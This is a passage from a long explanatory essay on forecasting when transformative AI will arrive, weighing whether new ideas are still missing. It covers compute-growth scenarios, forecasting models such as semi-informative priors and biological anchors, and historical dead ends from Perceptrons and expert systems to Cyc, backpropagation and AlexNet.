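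People who think a few ideas drive progress can point out that one new method roughly doubled the speed of the trend, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier data. People who expect steady progress can reply that the method combined two known techniques, reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, that it improved existing language models instead of replacing them, and that it arrived just as gains from larger models were shrinking. Millidge adds that reinforcement learning began to work well partly because language models could already sometimes succeed on their own. In 64 attempts, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will almost certainly have at least one success to learn from, while a model that solves it once in a million attempts will almost certainly have none.

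The dates don't perfectly fit a single breakthrough. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration on its own index in April of that year. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the start of the faster METR trend even earlier, around February or March, and includes several models that don't reason in that trend. Reasoning can't have improved models that lacked it, so at least part of the change had another cause, perhaps better data or more reinforcement learning of other kinds. The exact dates are uncertain because each trend rests on few models.

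The acceleration may also apply to fewer kinds of task than it appears to. The three measures that showed it concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. The fourth, which showed no acceleration, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, without other tools. Ho and Berg found essentially no gain from reasoning on about a tenth of the tests they examined, and little gain on tests of creative writing or of guessing where a photograph was taken.

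The history of reasoning training since its discovery resembles that of the transformer. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and its GPT-5 models on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came from training after the initial stage and from putting more compute into reinforcement learning. One idea again seems to have produced a long run of improvements as companies spent more on it. Forethought thinks the value of reasoning training probably grows with scale as the transformer's did, since small models gain less from it and stop improving sooner, but nobody has measured a curve like the one for the transformer.

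### If compute growth slows

Whether progress comes from new ideas or from old ones that work better at scale makes little difference to a forecast while compute keeps growing. If compute growth slows, the distinction can change the forecast by decades.

Suppose again that a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, that physical compute grows 2.6-fold a year, and that methods appear to become three times as efficient each year. The rows of the table differ only in how much of that threefold improvement would continue if compute stopped growing. The rest rises and falls with compute growth. In the middle column, compute growth slows to 1.6-fold a year, which is half its former rate on a logarithmic scale.

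| Progress in methods at fixed compute | Compute grows 2.6-fold a year | Compute grows 1.6-fold a year | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 3.4 years | 4.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.7-fold a year | 3.4 years | 5.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 1.3-fold a year | 3.4 years | 6.0 years | 26 years |

The first row assumes that progress comes from a supply of ideas that work at any scale. The second row is close to a comparison by Forethought, based on earlier figures from Gundlach and colleagues. In that comparison, methods take roughly twice as long to double in efficiency when compute is held fixed. This may still overstate progress at fixed compute, because most of the progress left in the comparison is the single step from the LSTM to the transformer. The third row uses Byrnes's estimate for learning algorithms since 2018 and leaves out data.

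A slowdown in compute growth adds one to three years, while a complete stop adds three to 23. A slowdown is much more likely, so the middle column is more useful for most forecasts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case, worse than any in the table, in which better methods help only up to a limit set by training compute. In that case, progress eventually stops if compute stops growing.

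Past progress at fixed compute may be a poor guide to what researchers would do if their compute stopped growing. They may have found so many ideas that work best at scale because they expected ever larger training runs and looked for ideas to suit them. Under a lasting shortage of compute, they might turn to getting more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do, and the third row would then be too pessimistic. But a shortage would also make some ideas harder to find, because researchers limited to small runs couldn't see the advantage of a method that helps only in large ones.

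Recent experience gives some support to the more optimistic rows. In early 2026, Ho noted that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data explained this more easily than scale-dependent ideas did. If data is the main source of progress, slower compute growth should slow progress less. But data could become a bottleneck for reasons unrelated to compute. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested were selections from the same collection of web pages, and the gains from selecting more carefully are limited. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that such limits would slow rapid progress without stopping it.

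Millidge saw the importance of data as a reason to expect AGI slightly later. Like Tworek, Millidge thinks that models that need new training data for each skill lack a learning ability that an AGI would have, and that teaching models every skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive. A reader replied that adding the missing skills to each new model could still automate most jobs, perhaps within a decade or so.

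## How forecasters estimate the number of missing ideas and the wait for them

Forecasters can't observe how many ideas AI still lacks or how long researchers will take to find them, so they work from things they can observe, such as past insights or years of failure. The resulting median dates range from about 2050 to after the year 3000.

### Counting the insights already found

The most direct attempt is an interactive model published in 2018 by the Median Group, a research organization. The group listed the major insights behind modern AI, some as old as China's Han dynasty, and dated each one. It defined an insight as an advance in understanding that lets machines do more without extra resources, so a faster chip doesn't count. The user guesses what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found, and the model estimates when they will find the rest. According to Epoch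 AI, the group counted discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM and fitted a straight line to those made since 1945.

A simplified version assumes that insights arrive at a constant rate. If researchers found a share s of them in the 73 years from 1945 to 2018, the rest will take another 73 × (1 − s) / s years, so the estimated wait depends heavily on the guess for s.

| Share found by 2018 | Further years needed | Date |
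|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 2026 |
| 80% | 18 | 2036 |
| 50% | 73 | 2091 |
| 25% | 219 | 2237 |
| 10% | 657 | 2675 |

Users who don't want to choose a share can use a Pareto distribution, which gives a lot of weight to the possibility that researchers have found only a tiny part of what they need. In the version that Epoch AI reviewed, the chance of advanced AI was 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, and the median date was after 3000. By the simplified formula, that median implies an even chance that researchers had found less than about 7% of the insights by 2018. Forecasters can't determine from the list of past insights whether 7% is a better guess than 70%.

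Epoch AI points out that the straight line could also be wrong in either direction. Researchers may have found the easiest insights first, which would slow them down later, or a growing field may find new ones faster. An insight's importance can also take years to become clear. Someone making a list in 2018 could have included the transformer, but could not have known how much its advantage would grow in larger training runs. Recent insights are therefore the easiest to leave out, which makes the current rate look too low. When Epoch AI's staff divided weight among five forecasting models, they gave this one 3%.

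### Estimating the chance from past failure

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy uses *semi-informative priors* instead of counting ideas. A prior is a probability chosen before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson treats AI research as a series of attempts that have all failed so far. The forecaster decides how likely the first attempt was to succeed, then lowers the chance of success after each failure.

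The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next attempt a chance of 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. This rule would have given the first attempt a 50% chance, which is absurd for AI in 1956, when the field began. A more general version replaces the 2 with a larger number, k, so the first attempt has a chance of 1/k and the next one after n failures has a chance of 1/(k + n). The chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is then

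m / (k + n + m − 1).

Davidson focused on the chance of AI by 2036, given that nobody had built it by 2020. If each year since 1956 counts as one attempt, there were 64 failed attempts by 2020 (n), and there would be up to 16 more by 2036 (m). Laplace's rule then gives a 20% chance. Setting k to 300, an illustrative value, gives 4.2%, and setting it to 1,000 gives 1.5%.

The failures are also evidence about k itself. The probability of 64 straight failures is 1.5% under Laplace's rule and 82% if k is 300. Someone who considered these two values of k equally likely in 1956 should have assigned a 98% probability to 300 by 2020. But the same failures have a 94% probability if k is 1,000, so they rule out very optimistic values but do little to distinguish moderate values from pessimistic ones.

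The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose an attempt is a fixed amount of research instead of a year. The field made 64 attempts by 2020 and, because it is growing fast, will make another 128 by 2036. With k still at 300, the chance of success by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 26%.

Epoch AI gives the model's overall results as 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. Its staff rated this the best of the models based on broad historical patterns. By design, the model excludes how close researchers seem to be to the goal, so a year of remarkable progress that falls short lowers the next year's estimate exactly as much as a year without progress. This is reasonable for someone who knows only how long the field has been trying, but anyone who has followed AI since 2020 knows much more.

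### Treating new ideas as extra compute

The best-known forecast of this kind assumes that better methods arrive at a steady pace and doesn't try to count the missing ideas. It belongs to a tradition of estimating when computers will match the brain. According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

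These early forecasts compared how many operations computers and brains do each second. Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) instead estimates how much compute it would take to train something comparable to a brain. It uses several reference points, called biological anchors, including the computation a brain does in a lifetime and all the computation evolution did to produce the brain. The estimates run from 10²⁴ to 10⁵² FLOP. Cotra weighted them and estimated when someone could afford a large enough training run as hardware got cheaper, willingness to spend grew and algorithms improved. Her median was around 2050.

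The forecast includes new ideas only as steady improvements in algorithms, which increase effective compute. Suppose a system would need 10³² FLOP with 2020 methods, and the largest affordable run in 2035 will be 10²⁹ FLOP. Methods then have to become a thousand times more efficient in fifteen years, which means doubling in efficiency about every eighteen months. If efficiency doubles only every three years, it rises 32-fold and the affordable run is still about 31 times too small. If it doubles every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, it rises about six-million-fold, far more than the system needs.

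This treatment works if a missing idea only makes AI more expensive to train. The forecast will be too early if more compute can't remove an obstacle, like the one in Karpathy's web agent project. It could be too late if a single discovery cuts the compute requirement as much as Byrnes expects.

By 2022 Cotra had brought her own median forward by about a decade, to 2040, partly because she now thought it more likely that scaling up deep learning would be enough. No formula in the model produces that probability.

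Epoch AI's staff weighted five models by how much they trusted each one, and gave biological anchors half of the weight. The weighted average had a median of 2089, but Epoch AI warned that this date depends heavily on the weights. Forecasts based on judgement instead of an explicit model had a combined median of 2045.

### How often a large idea arrives

Forecasters can also ask how often AI has had a breakthrough large enough to change its course. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025), Ryan Greenblatt assessed Anthropic's prediction that "powerful AI", meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel prizewinners in most disciplines, would arrive by early 2027. Greenblatt put the chance at about 6%, because it would probably take a breakthrough that pushed progress well above the existing trend. Breakthroughs that large seem to happen about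 once every ten years, at least for automating software engineering.

One reader checked the 6% estimate with Laplace's rule, which gives a trend that has held for six years a 22% chance of breaking within the next two. If half of those breaks are upwards, the chance of an upward break is 11%, and only some of those would be large enough. The two estimates are reasonably close, though both are very rough.

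Greenblatt's rate covers only surprises, since the trend already includes some substantial advances. It wasn't designed for estimating how long a missing idea will take. Greenblatt expects surprises to become rarer as the field grows, because the work of more people averages out, unless a few ideas are vastly more important than the rest. But a larger field should find any particular missing idea sooner, so that rate could rise while the rate of surprises falls.

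Still, one idea every ten years is a convenient rate for showing how the wait depends on the number of missing ideas. Suppose ideas arrive at random, with the same chance every year no matter when the last one arrived. If the average rate is r per year, the chance of at least one idea within t years is 1 − e^(−rt). The chance of at least three is 1 − e^(−rt) × (1 + rt + (rt)²/2).

| Ideas missing | Ideas found per year | Median wait | Chance of finding them all within five years |
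|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | 6.9 years | 39% |
| Three | 0.1 | about 27 years | 1.4% |
| One | 0.5 | 1.4 years | 92% |
| Three | 0.5 | 5.3 years | 46% |

Going from one missing idea to three makes the median wait about four times as long. It reduces the chance of an early result by a much larger factor, because the field would have to find all three ideas in quick succession.

The table assumes that researchers find the ideas one after another. If separate groups look for all three at once, each with its own 10% yearly rate, the median wait falls from 27 years to 16 and the five-year chance rises from 1.4% to 6%. Another model that Epoch AI reviewed has this parallel structure. It forecasts when people could simulate a whole human brain, which requires enough computing power, a willing funder, good enough scans and an understanding of how to run the result. The forecast date is when the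 last of these requirements is met. Epoch AI criticizes the model for treating them as independent, since better scans would probably help neuroscientists understand the brain.

The faster rate in the lower half of the table is an assumption. AI may help researchers find ideas sooner, but as of August 2026 the public evidence was mixed. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found a clear change in the pace of mathematical discovery but no appreciable acceleration in improvements to algorithms overall, which METR found puzzling.

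Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives another reason to expect a short wait. It argues that leading laboratories already have proposals for new paradigms but won't risk pursuing them while language models keep improving with scale. If scaling stopped working, the laboratories would spend a few confused months trying the proposals, and then progress would resume where it had stopped. If this is right, the ideas already exist, and the wait depends on how quickly laboratories can test them, as in the earlier search through twelve approaches.

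Reasoning models fit this account well, since they arrived just as larger models were bringing smaller gains, but continual learning fits it badly because researchers have been proposing solutions to catastrophic forgetting for decades. A laboratory may also have tried its proposals only in small experiments, which can't identify the ones that work best at scale. Testing them at scale could then take years and several very expensive training runs.

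### The chance that nothing is missing

The waits in the table apply only if at least one idea is missing. Many forecasters aren't sure of that, and their uncertainty can affect their timelines more than the rate at which ideas arrive.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that no idea is missing and a 50% chance that three are. If researchers find an average of 0.1 ideas a year, they have a 1.4% chance of finding all three within five years. The overall chance that they have everything they need by then is therefore 50% plus half of 1.4%, or about 51%. Someone who is certain that three ideas are missing, but expects researchers to find them five times as fast, gets 46%. At the original rate, a 20% chance that nothing is missing raises the figure from 1.4% to 21%, a larger increase than tripling the rate would produce.

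If only one idea is missing, the chance of having the necessary ideas within five years is 39%. Allowing a 50% chance that nothing is missing raises that figure to 70%, while making discovery five times as fast raises it to 92%, so the rate of discovery matters more in this case. Building and deploying the AI would take additional time.

A mixture like this also produces the long tails described earlier. With three possible missing ideas, found at a rate of 0.1 a year, the forecaster is 50% sure that researchers already have what they need, but reaches 90% only for a date 43 years away. A forecaster who reports only the median leaves out nearly everything the forecast implies about missing ideas.

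Forecasters should lower their probability that no ideas are missing if transformative AI takes longer than expected. Suppose transformative AI has a 90% chance of arriving within ten years if no ideas are missing. If three are missing, its chance is at most 8%, because all three must be found first and the chance of that happening within ten years is 8%. A forecaster who starts out thinking these two cases are equally likely should lower the probability that nothing was missing from 50% to about 10% if ten years pass without transformative AI.

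Forecasters have no comparable formula for choosing the initial weight. The AI Futures Project leaves questions such as whether current AI lacks original thinking or continual learning to informed intuition. There are too many arguments to model, so each person considers them and reaches their own view.

Forecasts like this can change without anyone finding a missing idea. Greenblatt raised the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30% in Redwood Research's 2026 *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering). Several new models had been better than expected, especially on large software projects where the results are easy to check and success doesn't depend on new ideas. Greenblatt had expected the time horizon on such projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it seemed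 to be around twenty times as long.

This is good evidence that existing methods can do more than Greenblatt thought, but weaker evidence that they can do everything, because the update came mostly from work that needs no new ideas. Greenblatt found that AI's judgement about less clear-cut decisions was still poor in many fields and improving more slowly.

### Multiplying the steps

If transformative AI depends on many steps succeeding, forecasters can also estimate the probability of each step and multiply them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. They counted AI as transformative only if it could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and was already operating at scale. Each probability below assumes that the steps it depends on succeed.

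| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
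| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Missing ideas account for only part of the low result. The probabilities of the first two steps multiply to 24%, so someone who was certain of both would still estimate only 1.7%. The 60% estimate for the algorithms isn't especially pessimistic. If one idea is missing, a 60% chance of finding it in twenty years corresponds to a rate of 0.046 a year, about half the rate suggested by Greenblatt's guess.

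Critics usually object that multiplying a long list of probabilities makes almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps have an even chance of all succeeding only if their probabilities average about 93%, and few people are that confident about events twenty years away. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that their framework is "almost fated to produce low odds" and discuss two ways it could be unfair.

Success at different steps may have a common cause. If ten steps each have a 60% chance of success, multiplying those chances gives a 0.6% chance that all ten succeed. But the 60% might be an average of two equally likely worlds, one where AI is fairly easy and each step has a 90% chance, and one where it is hard and each has a 30% chance. The chance of all ten succeeding is then about 17%, almost all of it from the easy world.

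A forecaster can avoid this mistake by raising the probability of each later step to reflect the earlier successes. In the example, the probability of the second step should be 75% instead of 60%, because success at the first makes the easy world more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they made such adjustments. They assumed far faster construction of chip factories and power plants than they would otherwise expect, but also higher risks of war and regulation, since governments would react to AGI. This approach is fair in principle, but whether they adjusted the numbers enough is a matter of judgement, because nobody has observed a world on the verge of AGI.

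The estimate could also be unfair because AI might bypass a step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their steps are general enough to cover different algorithms and routes. But their definition is much stricter than Karnofsky's, under which AI could be transformative just by doing science. That might not require robots, and the work could be worth far more than $25 an hour. Removing the robot and cost steps raises the result from 0.4% to about 4%.

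The cost step also depends on an unusually high estimate of the brain's computing power, 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Cotra's lowest figure for a lifetime of brain activity, 10²⁴ operations, is about 10¹⁵ a second over thirty years, at least 100,000 times less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for AGI needing up to 10,000 times more or less than their estimate, and gave a 20% chance that the requirement falls outside that range. Someone who started from Cotra's figure would still give the step a much higher probability than 16%.

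### What counts as one idea

Even a forecaster with complete knowledge of AI's history would have to decide what counts as a separate idea. Reasoning models combined two known techniques, so they could count as one new idea or none. The Chinchilla correction could count as a discovery or only as a fix for a mistake.

These choices affect the forecast even when the average wait is the same. Suppose several people agree that researchers will need ten years on average to find what is missing. If they assume one missing idea, arriving at a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of success within five years is 39%. With two ideas arriving at 0.2 a year, the chance is 26%, and with ten arriving at one a year, it is 3%. But the chance of still waiting after twenty years also falls, from 14% with one idea to 0.5% with ten. Many small steps make the date more predictable, as with the small efficiency gains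 described earlier.

The Median Group's method partly avoids this problem. If every past and future insight were split in two, the number still missing and the rate of discovery would both double, so the estimated date would stay the same. The error arises when forecasters take the rate from one list and the number missing from another. For instance, Greenblatt's once-a-decade breakthroughs are probably much larger than the smallest insights on a list that includes everything at least as significant as the LSTM.

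The wait also depends on whether AGI needs all of the missing ideas or only one. Suppose LeCun's world models, Sutton's continual learning and Chollet's program search each have a success rate of 0.1 per year, and researchers work on all three at once. If AGI needs all three, the chance of having them within five years is 6%. If any one is enough, the chance is 78%. Forecasters can't tell which case applies from a list of what current AI lacks, because one new method might supply several missing abilities.

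The philosopher Toby Ord responds to this uncertainty with a very wide forecast. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he argues that there isn't enough evidence to say precisely when AI will transform the world. He told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that his median was 2038 for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that major breakthroughs are still needed, but he couldn't rule out such AI arriving within nine months.

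## What past dead ends cost the field

Forecasters can use several large failures in AI's past to check their guesses about how much dead ends slow progress. Governments and companies spent heavily on machines that followed hand-written rules, while few people worked on neural networks, which now dominate the field. Whether investing in neural networks instead would have brought AI sooner depends on what else the field lacked.

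### The *Perceptrons* controversy

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, developed an early neural network called the perceptron. Each of its units multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Rosenblatt proved that his learning rule would find suitable weights whenever such weights existed, but the rule could train only one layer of units.

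Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT examined the limits of such machines in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). The simplest example is a unit that should output 1 if its two inputs, each 0 or 1, are different, and 0 if they are the same. It multiplies the inputs by weights a and b and outputs 1 if the sum is greater than a threshold t. Both a and b must be greater than t, because the unit should output 1 when either input alone is 1. The threshold can't be negative, because the unit should output 0 when both inputs are 0. But then a + b is also greater than t, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

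Rosenblatt's machines also had a layer of fixed detectors in front of the layer that learned. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can determine whether an image has an odd or even number of black squares only if at least one detector covers the whole image. They also proved that the machine can't determine whether a figure is in one piece if each detector is limited to a fixed number of points.

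A second layer that learns would solve the two-input problem. One unit can detect that at least one input is 1, another can detect that both are, and a third can turn on only when the first is on and the second is off. But in 1969 nobody had an efficient way to train several layers. Minsky and Papert gave an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to more layers would be "sterile", and said that checking this was an important research problem. Many readers treated this guess as part of the proof. The textbook chapter *Minsky and Papert’s Analysis* compares the theorems with the false conclusions people drew from them, such as that neural networks are useless for vision, and estimates that the confusion delayed the field by more than a decade.

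The book can't have caused all of that, because much of the decline came before it. Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*. Bernard Widrow's group had already moved on to signal processing, and a team at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt carried on, but he couldn't get the money for a large machine. His main supporter, the Office of Naval Research, could offer grants of around $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA, the military agency that could pay millions, preferred symbolic AI. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

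His colleague David Block published the group's main reply. Block said that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure, since perceptron researchers were already more interested in networks with several layers. He also pointed out that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. These were reasonable answers, but Block had no method for training networks with several layers and could only hope that someone would find one.

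In a 1996 paper, Olazaran argues that the official reading of the book, that neural networks had to be abandoned, resulted from symbolic AI becoming an institution with its own funding and authority. His account helps explain why people treated a guess about larger networks as a theorem, but it is much weaker evidence that the networks would have worked with more support. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Yovits may have been defending the agency's decisions, but the computing figures below suggest he was largely right.

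In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the work and that he and Minsky thought neural networks were a waste of money and effort. They were trying to recognise a failure early, which had helped in the earlier example of the twelve approaches. They saved little money, at most hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in Rosenblatt's case, and the approach they discouraged turned out to be premature.

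### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation project

Symbolic AI had its greatest commercial success with expert systems, which apply rules that programmers write after interviewing specialists. XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used from 1980 to choose the parts for customers' computers, saved the company an estimated $40 million over six years. By 1985, companies around the world were spending more than $1 billion on AI, much of it on expert systems.

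Rule-writing stopped being worthwhile because large collections of rules were so hard to maintain. Each new rule can interfere with any existing one. A system with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs that might conflict, and one with 10,000 rules has about 50 million. XCON grew to thousands of rules, and its programmers had to change about half of them each year as the company's products changed. Expert systems couldn't learn from their mistakes, so people had to find and fix every error. They could also give absurd answers in slightly unusual cases, because their rules came from specialists, who rarely think to mention what everyone knows.

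The market for computers built to run LISP, the main language of symbolic AI, was worth about half a billion dollars a year when it collapsed in 1987. Ordinary workstations had become fast enough to run the same programs more cheaply.

Japan's government had made a similar bet with its Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost more than $400 million. The planners wanted to build parallel computers for logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. They hoped these computers would hold conversations, translate languages and give expert advice. Engineers built working machines, but ordinary processors improved so quickly that the special ones offered little advantage. However fast the machines were, they also couldn't supply the facts that nobody had written down.

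Both efforts taught researchers something useful about how much knowledge ordinary tasks require, but they were expensive. It is less clear that they delayed neural networks. If Japan had spent the same money on parallel computers for neural networks, its machines would have needed to be far faster than the best of their time to change the outcome. Danny Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, a massively parallel American computer of 1985, told Web of Stories that people ran neural networks on it, but that it was still "thousands of times too slow".

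### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought expert systems failed because they lacked common sense, and in 1984 he started Cyc to supply it by hand. The project employed people to write down everyday facts in a form a computer could reason with. Lenat (1995) gives examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough of these facts, it would learn the rest by reading and by doing its own experiments.

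In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice as much. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total after 40 years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and reports no evidence of general intelligence. So the project used about as much labour as Lenat's higher estimate and produced 60 times as many rules, but the system still couldn't teach itself.

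The rate of rule-writing shows this too. According to *CYC*, Lenat's 1995 account, 100 person-years of work had produced about a million hand-written axioms, or 10,000 per person-year. The average over the whole project was about 15,000 per person-year. If Cyc had begun to learn mostly by itself, the rate should have risen far more, although the two counts may not include exactly the same kinds of entry.

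Cyc had some uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc spotted a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc inferred that they knew each other. But before Cyc could start on a new problem, its staff had to interview specialists and read the client's documents, much as the builders of expert systems did.

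The Cyc project probably had very little effect on when advanced AI will arrive. Two thousand person-years over 40 years is an average of 50 people, some of whom might not have worked on AI otherwise. Lenat's main assumption was that people had to enter common sense by hand because hardly anyone publishes it, even in books for children. This turned out to be wrong, as language models have since picked up a great deal of it from text that people wrote for other reasons. In 1984 nobody had enough digital text or computing power to find that out.

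### How failure spread to the rest of AI

Cyc kept its funding for decades, but other failures led to cuts that also affected researchers uninvolved in those failures. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. According to Olazaran, Lighthill thought automation research should stay close to engineering and brain modelling close to psychology and neurobiology, with robotics absorbed into those two areas. That left little reason to fund AI as a separate field, and Britain ended its support for AI research at most universities.

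In the United States, the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 defence budget required military research to have a direct military use. A colleague at Cornell said Rosenblatt was one of its victims, but growth in American science funding had already slowed from about 1965. After expert systems disappointed their buyers, the Pentagon's research agency began further cuts in 1987. Roger Schank, an AI researcher, had warned in 1984 of a chain reaction in which pessimism among researchers spreads to the press and then to funders, resulting in what people called an AI winter.

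Cuts like these can do more damage than the failure that prompted them. Cancelling only the failed approach frees people for other work, but cutting the whole field also stops some of the alternatives. Rosenblatt's work, for instance, was an alternative to the symbolic programs that Lighthill and others found disappointing. The damage was uneven, though. Olazaran notes that neural network research stayed relatively strong in Europe through the 1970s, mostly among people studying the brain, so some of it survived because its funders didn't think of it as AI.

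### Could deep learning have come earlier?

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. It depends on backpropagation, the method Block lacked in 1970. Backpropagation compares a network's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the error. Training then adjusts all the weights to reduce the error and repeats the process many times.

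People invented backpropagation several times. Liu, in *Backstory of Backpropagation*, credits Seppo Linnainmaa with the first version, in a 1970 master's thesis in Finnish that had nothing to do with neural networks. Paul Werbos developed it in 1971 but couldn't get it published until around 1982, the year David Rumelhart reinvented it. A 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular. Hooker traces the idea back further, to 1963.

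Liu is puzzled that Rosenblatt's generation missed backpropagation, since control engineers already had very similar mathematics in the 1950s. Liu suggests that this was partly bad luck and partly because researchers modelled their units on neurons, which they thought of as either firing or not firing. A small change in a weight usually has no effect on such a unit's output, so backpropagation has no useful gradient to work with. In 1962 Rosenblatt tried to pass errors backwards using rules of thumb, but he never found a reliable method.

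The other main ingredient was the convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across an entire image and so needs far fewer weights. Kunihiko Fukushima had a version by 1982. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes. Yet deep learning became the leading approach to image recognition only in 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. According to Hinton's lecture slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right answer for 16.4% of the images, compared with 26.1% for the best rival.

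The case that neglect caused a long delay is strongest for small networks. Papert wrote in 1988 that researchers could easily have run the influential new demonstrations in 1970. Readers of *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay about the episode, make a similar point about the best-known successes of the following years, which used networks with only around 20,000 weights.

Anyone with backpropagation and access to a CDC 6600, the fastest computer of the mid-1960s, could have had a digit reader some twenty years early. Training the 1989 postcode reader took about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations. The CDC 6600 performed roughly a million a second, so it would have finished in about 18 hours. A well-known backgammon program from the early 1990s needed about 2 × 10¹³ operations, which would have taken the same machine nearly eight months.

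It is unclear whether anybody would have paid for such a network. A computer engineer who replied to the essay pointed out that a neural network has to fetch all its weights to produce each answer, while an ordinary program reuses a small amount of code. Memory was extremely expensive, and conventional programs could already read printed characters. Small networks weren't enough of an improvement on those programs to justify the cost.

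AlexNet is a very different case. The table compares it with the postcode reader.

| | Postcode reader (1989) | AlexNet (2012) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 9,760 | 60 million | 6,000 |
| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million | 165 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 8 million |
| Training time | 3 days | 5 to 6 days | 2 |

According to Creative Strategies' *Robots That See, Part 1*, the postcode reader was trained on a Sun workstation with 64 megabytes of memory. AlexNet's parameters alone, at four bytes each, take up 240 megabytes. Even with enough memory, the workstation would have needed about 60,000 years to train AlexNet. The fastest supercomputers of 1990 could do roughly 10 billion operations a second, so one running at full speed might have trained it in about nineteen months. That was physically possible, but no government would have given its best computer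 to an unproven image classifier for so long.

AlexNet was trained on two gaming chips, so a richer laboratory could have trained a similar network earlier. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every one to two years, a laboratory spending 100 times as much could have done it 7 to 13 years sooner, between about 1999 and 2005. It would also have needed a million labelled photographs, which were much harder to collect before people began posting pictures online.

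Hinton's slides give four reasons why backpropagation disappointed people after 1986: labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, researchers chose the starting weights badly, and they used the wrong kind of unit. The figure for computers fits the table, since AlexNet's two chips were about four million times as fast as the Sun workstation. But in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton had said that computers were only thousands of times too slow and datasets hundreds of times too small. The estimates probably grew because networks kept improving with more data and faster computers, which changed what counted as "working".

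Better ideas could have fixed the bad starting weights and the wrong kind of unit without new hardware. But by the 1990s most machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation and preferred support vector machines, which were simpler, needed less expertise and had a better theory behind them. Hinton wrote in his slides, "We all drew the wrong conclusions about why it failed." This second period of neglect may have mattered more than the one after *Perceptrons*, because by then computers were approaching the necessary speed.

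A modern laptop can train a copy of the postcode reader in about 90 seconds, so we can check how much today's ideas alone would have helped in 1989. The table shows how many of 2,007 test images the copy misread using original or modern methods, and using the original amount of data or about seven times as much.

| Training methods | 7,291 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Those of 1989 | 82 | 54 |
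| Modern | 32 | 24 |

Modern methods remove about 60% of the errors without more data or a larger network. Training would have taken nearly 12 days instead of three on the original workstation, which was feasible. So researchers in 1989 lacked ideas that would have helped them immediately. But after these changes, further improvements to the method brought little, and the obvious next step was a larger network, which they didn't have the computers to train.

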